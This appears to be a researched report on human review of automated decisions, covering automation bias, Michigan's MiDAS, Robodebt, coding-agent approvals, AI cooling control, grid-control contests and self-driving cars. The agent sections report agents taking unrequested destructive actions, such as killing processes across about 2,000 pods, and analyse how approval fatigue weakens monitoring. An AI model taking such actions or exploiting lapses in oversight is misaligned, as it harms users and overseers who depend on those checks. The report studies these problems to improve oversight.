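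People who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI. Overall the AI improved their estimates, but about 7% of the time they gave up a good estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. An earlier review that Recchia and colleagues cite found that a heavy mental workload makes automation bias worse. This is a concern for grid operators, whose workload is heaviest in an emergency.

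People follow some wrong advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, either from an AI or supposedly from a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. Replacing a company's AI with a senior colleague's recommendations therefore probably wouldn't make its operators much more sceptical.

### Rare errors and long shifts

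The most obvious difference between these experiments and a control room is that the advice in a control room is rarely wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and half of the answers in the last agent study were wrong. Researchers use high error rates so that they have enough errors to study. With an error rate of 1%, the 27 radiologists would have seen a total of only about 11 wrong suggestions in 1,080 readings, far too few to compare three levels of experience.

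People tend to miss things that they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same is true of AI errors, an operator who encounters one a month will catch a smaller share than the laboratory figures suggest.

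Other differences could make operators better than the participants at catching the AI's mistakes. Operators know their network, have instruments that don't depend on the AI, and will have to deal with the consequences if the power fails. Most participants had used the AI for an hour or less and risked nothing. The MASAI trial is encouraging, because radiologists in real screening work stayed effective although only about one woman in 200 had a detectable cancer. But a radiologist always has an image to examine, whereas an operator may have to notice that an alarm hasn't come when the AI misses a shortage.

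Short experiments also can't detect a loss of skill, which Bainbridge expected in people who leave their work to a machine. Sánchez describes one attempt to measure it, at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. These doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months, whereas an operator may work with the same system for twenty years.

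These experiments usually don't distinguish between small and large errors. They count a slightly wrong category and a missed cancer as one error each, so their catch rates may not apply to the few errors that cause most of the harm.

Planting errors in operators' normal shifts would test them under more realistic conditions but would produce results slowly. At one planted error a week, it would take more than six months to get the 29 catches in a row that support a catch rate of 90%.

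## Records of systems that ran with and without human review

Most evidence from real workplaces comes from old decisions that someone later checked, because few organisations plant errors in their employees' work. One of the most useful sets comes from the US state of Michigan, where the unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. A computer made some of these accusations alone, and the agency made others after an investigator had looked at the file.

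The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for people who seemed to have claimed benefits for weeks when they were earning wages. MiDAS decided most cases itself and passed the rest to investigators. After pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress, the agency reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

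| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Michigan's penalty for fraud was 400% of the overpayment, so a person wrongly found to have committed fraud could owe $5,000 after being overpaid $1,000. The state took the money from people's wages and tax refunds. It also brought criminal charges, and in July 2017 it dropped those against 186 people, according to the Associated Press (2017).

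A higher figure, 93%, came out earlier, in December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* reported it along with the total number of cases MiDAS had flagged, 53,633. By then the agency had reviewed only 22,427 of them, all decided by computer alone. It overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462, the Associated Press reported. If that first batch is part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the computer-only cases it reviewed afterwards. The 93% is therefore accurate for the first batch but too high for the computer's decisions as a whole, and it doesn't cover the cases that went to investigators.

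### What the investigators' 44% means

The error rate was 85% for cases the computer handled alone and 44% for cases that went to investigators, but the investigators may not have caused all of that difference. The agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For instance, investigators may have received more of the cases in which the claimant had answered a letter, while people who had moved house and never saw the letter stayed with the computer. The agency may also have moved some cases from one group to the other, because in May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", several thousand more than the 22,589 in the final investigator group.

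According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Wrongly charging them a 400% fraud penalty was still a serious error, but a different one from billing someone who owed nothing.

The 44% is the share of wrong findings among the cases investigators confirmed. The review left out cases they looked at and dropped, so the figure also doesn't measure the share of errors they missed. Suppose MiDAS sent investigators 10,000 cases, of which 8,500 were wrong, the same proportion as in the computer-only group. If they confirmed all 1,500 correct cases and about 1,180 of the wrong ones, 44% of their findings would be wrong, but they would have caught 86% of the errors. If only 44% of the cases were wrong when they arrived, investigators who confirmed everything would also have 44% wrong findings, but they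 would have caught no errors. Without a count of the dropped cases, the Michigan record is compatible with either possibility.

The review left out 4,955 cases that had gone through appeal, which adds to the uncertainty, because the people with the clearest evidence of a mistake were probably among the most likely to appeal. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of all agency decisions that came before them. By then the agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone.

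### An error that the computer and the investigators shared

The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the rate. In May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives these reasons:

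| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A tribunal had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. The agency divided the quarter's wages evenly among the weeks, so a person who worked for six weeks and then lost her job appeared to have earned wages during the seven weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging as proof that somebody had worked.

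The computer's and the investigator's errors were correlated because both relied on the average. An investigator who accepted the average had no reason to doubt the computer's finding, however carefully she read the file. Without the reversals due to averaging, the reversal rate in these cases would have been about 20% instead of 47.5%. The agency could have prevented most of the errors in this group by asking employers for weekly wages, but a second investigator with the same averages would have prevented very few.

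During the review, though, the agency reversed any finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers didn't cooperate. Some of the 72% may therefore have been real fraud that nobody could prove.

According to Government Technology, records show that officials should have known about the system's data problems more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped using it without human intervention. Since then, trained staff have made every fraud finding, and they contact the claimant or the employer if they need more information.

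Staff review can also harm claimants by delaying payments. A later state audit found that the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations by December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The backlog followed an enormous number of claims during the pandemic, some of them presumably fraudulent. But waiting a year for review harms an honest claimant without wages about as much as a wrongful refusal does.

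### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, that tried to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported to the department with those their employers had reported to the tax office. A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview from the commission's report.

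Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only a total for a longer period, sometimes the whole year. If a recipient didn't explain a difference between the two records, the program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

A student might earn A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stop work and claim benefits for the other sixteen. She truthfully reports no income while claiming. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, the program calculates from that average that she was overpaid A$175 in each of the sixteen fortnights, and bills her for A$2,800 when she owes nothing. Under Robodebt she could also face a 10% penalty, another A$280.

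Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in The Conversation that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide. It works only for people with steady earnings, who are less likely to need benefits for part of the year.

Before Robodebt, the department treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to look at a file. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the recipient, and if necessary required the employer to say exactly what it had paid and when. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their real income.

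Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later versions added more years. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. A notice isn't a full review, but this was about fifty times as many cases as officers had handled. The new cases were also weaker, because the earlier reviews had taken the most suspicious files from each year. The Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money. Extending the search to less suspicious cases meant that a larger share of the accusations would be false.

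Estimates of the damage differ because they count different things:

- The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business.
- It actually collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or nearly A$2,000 each on average.
- Bill Shorten, the minister for government services when the Commission reported, put the number of victims at 433,000. A statement from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it above 500,000.

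The government later reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, repaid the money, and agreed to pay about A$112 million in compensation. The demands had driven some recipients to despair, and the Commissioner described an account of one young man's suicide.

### Removing the officers and changing the rule

In Robodebt, the department removed the officers and also began to treat an average as proof of a debt. People often cite the scheme as an example of what happens when a government replaces officials with a computer, but that describes only the first change. Comparing the versions of the scheme helps to separate the effects of the two changes.

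| Version | Basis for a debt if the recipient didn't respond | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Payment details from the employer | Gathered and judged the evidence |
| 2015 pilot and manual version | The averaged tax data | Handled cases by hand |
| Online version, 2016 onwards | The averaged tax data | As little as possible |

In the 2015 versions, people processed the cases but still raised debts from the tax data when nobody answered. An official who had to apply that rule would have billed the student for the same A$2,800. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that the department's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Putting a person back in charge of each case would not have made the averaging lawful.

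The government never ran a system that worked without officers but still required actual fortnightly earnings, so Robodebt can't show how much harm automation would have done with a sound method. Such a system might have worked fairly well. For example, it might have automatically asked employers for payment dates and dropped any case where they didn't answer.

Removing the officers increased the number of people harmed. At 20,000 files a year, the officers would have needed 43 years to get through the first 866,857 cases, and public criticism or a court would probably have stopped them long before then. The slow pace of human work limited the harm a bad rule could do, much as a fixed cap limits how many customers a command can disconnect.

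The department also made recipients responsible for catching errors. On the scale of automation described earlier, the program acted unless the person who would have to pay vetoed it in time. In the pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so even if all of them had corrected the record, the share of errors caught could hardly have exceeded 40%.

In practice it was probably much lower. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left off the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. It asked for earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's annual total, which was correct, without any warning of how the department would use it. The program then averaged the total and raised a debt.

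Managers had plenty of warnings about the scheme, although keeping officers might have helped, since they could have reported payslips that contradicted the averages. The social services department's own lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began. A tribunal found averaging unlawful in March 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also examined it in 2017, but officials misled the investigation and it didn't expose the illegality.

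Australia had several institutions that could have stopped Robodebt, and none did. This raises a doubt about Ben Green's proposal, described earlier, to rely on institutional oversight rather than individual reviewers. However, Green wants evidence and public scrutiny before an agency starts using an algorithm, and most of these institutions became involved after the scheme had begun. The Commission recommended a new body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body would help only if agencies had to give it accurate information.

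### Software agents that ask for approval

MiDAS and Robodebt applied one rule to everybody, so a single error could recur hundreds of thousands of times. Software agents instead choose their actions as they go, and users can often switch between approving each action and letting the agent work alone. The companies that run the agents can see which option users choose.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files, run commands and change live systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used it up to early 2026, when, by default, it asked for permission before each action.

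| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step an agent takes and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

Not every interruption is a caught error. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions even if they supervised no better than beginners. People still using the product after 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the beginning.

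Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, because they were checking less, or both.

Anthropic also studied about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step is harder when there are many steps, so people supervise less on the tasks where errors may be hardest to find. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

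By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that asking users for approval wasn't working well. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. For several subscription plans, Anthropic replaced routine requests with an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

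People who read every command could still approve 97% of them, since even a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. Stronger evidence that people aren't reading comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers rejected a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review to the check would have stopped only six more commands, or about 90% in all.

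Users are less passive about larger decisions. They approve nearly every command Claude Code proposes, but they reject 39% of its plans. A rejected plan isn't necessarily wrong, since the user may just prefer another approach, but the rejection rate shows that users pay attention to the plans.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database.

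This comparison has some of the same weaknesses as Michigan's. Users chose how to work, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions of one kind than of the other, the percentages would differ even if the real rates of harm were equal. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product. The results still give good reason to doubt that routine approval protects people much, but they don't show that the automatic check more than halves the risk.

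The check prevents some accidents. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and from deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. Commands like these could take down a cloud service. It is harder to know how often the check blocks correct actions. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, reports a blocked action in about 10% of sessions but doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

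Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour. He points out that the check would still have let 11% of the planted commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage, which is an independent safeguard.

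### How developers supervise agents

Usage data records clicks but not what people were thinking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised programming agents. They found four kinds of work:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it must never delete
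- agreeing on a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small pieces
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result

The developers rarely watched the agent at work. Most looked at its reasoning only when something else, such as an unusually long run, had made them suspicious. When they spotted a problem, some found that correcting the agent partway through didn't work, so they stopped it and started again. They put most of their effort into planning and into reviewing the finished code.

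They also put in more effort when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know what it did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. In the earlier example, the supervisor who had too little time also did better by concentrating on the risky cases.

But when reviewing code, the developers relied on shortcuts. Many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before.

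Tests can be an excellent check because their results don't depend on how tired the developer is. But if an agent misunderstands the task and writes both the program and the tests, the program can pass every test and still be wrong. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but an unclear prompt can mislead both, just as an averaged wage misled both MiDAS and the investigators.

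The study doesn't measure how many errors any of these methods caught. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents have also become much more capable since the summer of 2025, so developers may now delegate longer tasks that are harder to review.

### Whether agents push people out of supervision

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give the most pessimistic reading of this evidence in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more text and takes more actions than a person can follow, and the person also has their own work to do. Repeated requests for approval tire them, so they start to approve without reading. They also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

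Their argument then goes beyond Bainbridge's. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, a developer who treats approval as a sign of success will train agents to produce more of it. The supervisor's declining attention then affects both the AI's error rate and the catch rate, which the formula for expected harm treats as separate.

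Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since a tired user may not read them and the explanations can be wrong.

Their argument about fatigue has good support. Testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as the requests accumulated, much as the theory predicts. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It comes mostly from other kinds of work, from self-reports, and from an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The interviews with developers can't show a decline because they took place only once, and they aren't fully independent support because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers. The paper describes the feedback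 loop in training as a possibility but doesn't measure it.

Anthropic's figures are the main evidence on the other side. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, although they would be expected to interrupt less if agents simply pushed people out. Anthropic concludes that effective supervision means being able to intervene when it matters, and it argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because fewer approvals make its product more convenient, but the conclusion can still be correct. If developers who approve each command catch only about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little protection by stopping, provided that they use the time to review plans and results.

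The two sides also recommend some of the same things. Mitchell and colleagues propose limiting what an agent may do without permission, reviewing finished batches of work instead of single steps, and automating checks that don't need judgement. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. Planted errors would help settle the disagreement, because nobody has published the share of an agent's real mistakes that experienced users catch when they let it run and interrupt it. Without that figure, a rising interruption rate could accompany either a good catch rate or a poor one.

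Interrupting an agent also helps only if there is still time to prevent or undo the damage. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those would make about one request in every 125 actions, few enough that a person might read each one carefully. This works only if irreversible actions are recognised in advance. In Anthropic's data, Claude judged which actions were irreversible, and an agent that wrongly believed a deletion could be undone would not ask for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's important changes to live systems that customers depend on.

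## Trials and operating data from cooling, power grids and road vehicles

Few infrastructure companies have used the same kind of AI first to recommend actions and then to act automatically. Google did this with data-centre cooling. Power-grid operators have mostly used AI only to advise. Some cars now drive with nobody at the wheel, while others steer themselves but rely on a driver to step in.

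### Google's move from advice to control

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that neural networks learned from past sensor readings to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommendations that would break operating limits. In a test on a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40%, and overhead, all the energy not used by the computers, fell by 15%.

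Operators had to vet each recommendation and carry it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that following its advice took too much effort, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

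The system that followed acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent three minutes on each of those decisions would need more than 14 hours a day. Each cycle works like this:

1. Thousands of sensors send their readings to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
2. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and any that break a list of safety limits written by the operators.
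3. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre.
4. The local control system checks the action against its own limits, then carries it out.

If the AI breaks a safety limit, the controls automatically and gradually switch to a neutral state, to avoid sudden changes in how the equipment runs. Operators can turn the AI off at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controls then take over. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

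Cooling suits this design because an older controller that already works can take over. But the two sets of limits do not protect against a faulty thermometer that both systems read.

The direct-control system improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. The 30% is not directly comparable with the recommender's 40%, because it is an average against past performance, measured as energy per unit of cooling, while the 40% comes from a test at one data centre. The direct-control system's narrower operating range may also have reduced its savings.

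All these figures are the company's own. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim in 2018 because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. The bigger gap for assessing safety is that Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safeguards blocked an action or how often an operator switched the AI off.

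### Later cooling trials

DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that makes building controls, ran a more careful test. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month experiments at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had already tuned the conventional controller for the trial.

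The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. It could guarantee that it met the action limits by never choosing a forbidden setting. To meet the sensor limits, it had to predict the effects of its actions, such as whether the water would become too warm an hour later, and those predictions could be wrong. Separate checks in the building's control system could alter an unsafe action before it reached the equipment. In one experiment with published results, the AI kept within the sensor limits about as often as the conventional controller did. Neither always kept within them, partly because some limits turned out to be too tight.

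Luo and colleagues also explain how a confidence filter can work. They trained several networks on the same data, in different orders and from different starting points, and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. This catches errors on which the networks differ, but it misses correlated errors, where the data lead all the networks to the same wrong answer and their agreement is taken as confidence.

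The researchers also found that some models predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the proposed action at all. The old controller had nearly always done the same thing, so the models had little to learn from. Such a model would score well on a test of prediction accuracy but be useless for choosing an action. The researchers found the fault only by changing the inputs and checking whether the predictions changed.

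*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. Newer evidence includes savings of 14–21% from an AI controller in a working data centre, cited in the digital-twin paper. FLUIX AI (2026), a start-up that sells cooling software, reports that its system ran a small Tennessee data centre for several months within limits set by the operators, without breaching the service agreement. PUE fell from 1.36 to 1.27, and the customer kept the system on.

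This is a press release, and "several months" is a short time to look for rare failures. If the AI was in control for 90 days without a breach, that shows with 95% confidence only that breaches happen on fewer than about one day in 30.

Most data-centre operators don't yet trust AI to control their equipment. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 71% of respondents would trust a trained AI to analyse sensor data or rank alarms, but only 31% would let it choose equipment settings within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let it change the equipment's configuration, slightly more than the year before. The survey asked about AI in general, and Uptime suspects that some of the caution reflects reports of errors by AI in other business software.

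### How a simulated grid goes dark

Researchers test unproven AI systems on simulated power grids rather than national ones. The best-known simulations are from the "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests, which the French grid operator RTE helped to create. An agent controls a simulated network for a week in five-minute steps, making 2,016 decisions. It can switch lines on or off, rearrange connections inside substations, or change power stations' output, while demand varies and lines fail.

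Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, explain the scoring used in 2020. An agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as an agent that never acts, and 80 for getting through the week, with up to 20 more for cutting operating costs further. The final score is the average over 24 weeks, and the winners of the two tracks scored 59 and 51.

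An average like this can hide blackouts. An agent that scores 80 in each of 20 weeks and causes an immediate blackout in the other four averages 50, nearly as much as one of the winners. The contest also ended a run as soon as any customer lost power, so cutting off a village counted the same as cutting off a region.

A blackout can begin with one bad switching decision. Suppose three lines, A, B and C, each carry 80 megawatts into a city, and B can carry at most 110 megawatts and C at most 130. If the AI agent disconnects A, perhaps to relieve another part of the grid, the flow splits equally between B and C. Each then carries 120 megawatts, which is within C's limit but above B's.

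Under the rules of the 2026 contest, a line disconnects itself if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or at once if it carries more than twice its limit. The agent also can't touch a line again for three steps after switching it. By the time it can reconnect A, B is about to trip, so there is very little time to intervene. If B trips, C has to carry all 240 megawatts, nearly twice its limit, and soon trips as well. The city then loses power, even though the only wrong decision was the first one.

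*Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2021) describes a case from a predecessor of this simulator. One action by an agent overloaded a line, three more lines followed, and the whole grid failed.

### What a check adds in simulation

One of the leading entries in the 2026 contest, part of a European project called AI4REALNET, gives unusually direct evidence about safeguards. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that generates possible actions and simulates most of them ten minutes ahead before choosing one. The controller completed 189 of 208 test weeks.

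That is about one failure for every 20,000 decisions. But the system makes 2,016 decisions a week, so even this low error rate means one failed week in eleven, or nearly five a year. A real grid might do better, because the simulated network loses lines much more often than a real one would.

The researchers then removed parts of the controller and ran it again on another 764 simulated weeks.

| Controller | Weeks completed out of 764 |
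|---|---|
| Complete controller | 706 |
| Without the longer safety check | 688 |
| Without the optimiser | 631 |
| No action at all | 152 |
| The optimiser alone | 70 |

The optimiser is an existing program that calculates changes to generation and storage from a simplified model of the grid. Acting alone, it did worse than an agent that never acted. Inside the controller, where its proposals had to pass a more realistic simulation, it added 75 completed weeks. A system that makes poor decisions alone can therefore make useful proposals if something reliable checks them, and the checker doesn't have to be a person. The complete controller had other tools too, so the gain can't all be attributed to the check.

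When a line is already overloaded, the longer safety check looks 40 minutes ahead and replaces the chosen action if another would keep the grid running longer. It saved 34 weeks that the controller would otherwise have lost, but another 16 weeks failed only when the check was switched on, so automatic safeguards make wrong overrides too. Both checks rely on the controller's own forecasts and ignore unannounced outages, so they are less independent than a trip switch.

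### What grid operators let AI do

RTE researchers Marot, Donnot and colleagues wrote in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) that purely autonomous agents would not run grids in the near future, because the reliability requirements are so high. They designed a contest in which an agent warns the operator ahead of time when it has little confidence in its next action. Each warning uses up part of a limited attention budget. An agent that warns about everything exhausts the budget, which roughly mimics how an operator stops listening after too many warnings.

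Five years later, AI tools in control rooms still mostly make recommendations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first such tools in a working control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves every decision to them. OATI, a software vendor, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the California grid operator CAISO uses a group of AI agents to manage outages each day, and that people keep the final authority. The German electrical engineers' association VDE (2026) describes GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis but doesn't intervene in the grid.

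This caution is in line with the advice from CISA and its partners on operational technology. But grids already rely on some automation, such as protective devices that have long disconnected overloaded lines automatically. Grid companies let a simple device with one well-understood job act alone, but require a person to approve any switching proposed by a model that compares thousands of options.

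It is less clear whether that person catches the model's mistakes. Users rated GridOptions highly in a study of user experience, but operators can like a tool and still follow its bad advice. AI4REALNET has prepared a more thorough evaluation. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, it includes 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload, trust and the AI's reliability. These are plans for tests, so they don't show how often operators catch the AI's mistakes. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project has also released its grid assistant, AINETUS, as open-source software. Other grid companies could therefore run their own tests.

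Operators may do better than the volunteers in most experiments because they have tools to check the AI's plan. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers who already work out solutions by hand and test them in a simulator before acting. Running the AI's plan through that simulator gives an operator evidence the AI didn't supply. This takes time, though, and the simulator helps less if it starts from the same false meter readings as the AI.

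### Driverless taxis and supervised cars

A driverless taxi and a car with driver assistance both steer and brake without a person's approval, so both are automatic decision systems. In the car with driver assistance, a driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake.

The largest body of data on driverless taxis comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, compares the crash rates of its cars with those of human drivers in the same American cities up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though that figure is based on a handful of cases.

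Insurance claims follow the same pattern. In a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, people made two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Swiss Re used its own claims data for the comparison, but the study isn't independent because Waymo co-wrote it.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, found a more mixed result in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human drivers in most comparable situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and about twice as high in turns. The study covered many vehicles from several companies, some with test drivers aboard. It compared the circumstances of crashes without knowing how many miles each kind of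 vehicle had driven in those circumstances, so it is better evidence of where automated vehicles do worse than of how safe they are overall.

In the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with its driver-supervised Autopilot system in use and one per 1.29 million miles without it. These rates aren't directly comparable, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile than city streets.

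Suppose every car crashes once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 1 million miles in town, whether or not assistance is on. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of unassisted miles are on motorways, cars crash once every 3.1 million miles with assistance and once every 1.3 million without it. Assistance has no effect in this example, but it appears to make driving more than twice as safe. Noah Goodall, an American transport researcher, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' age and found that most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

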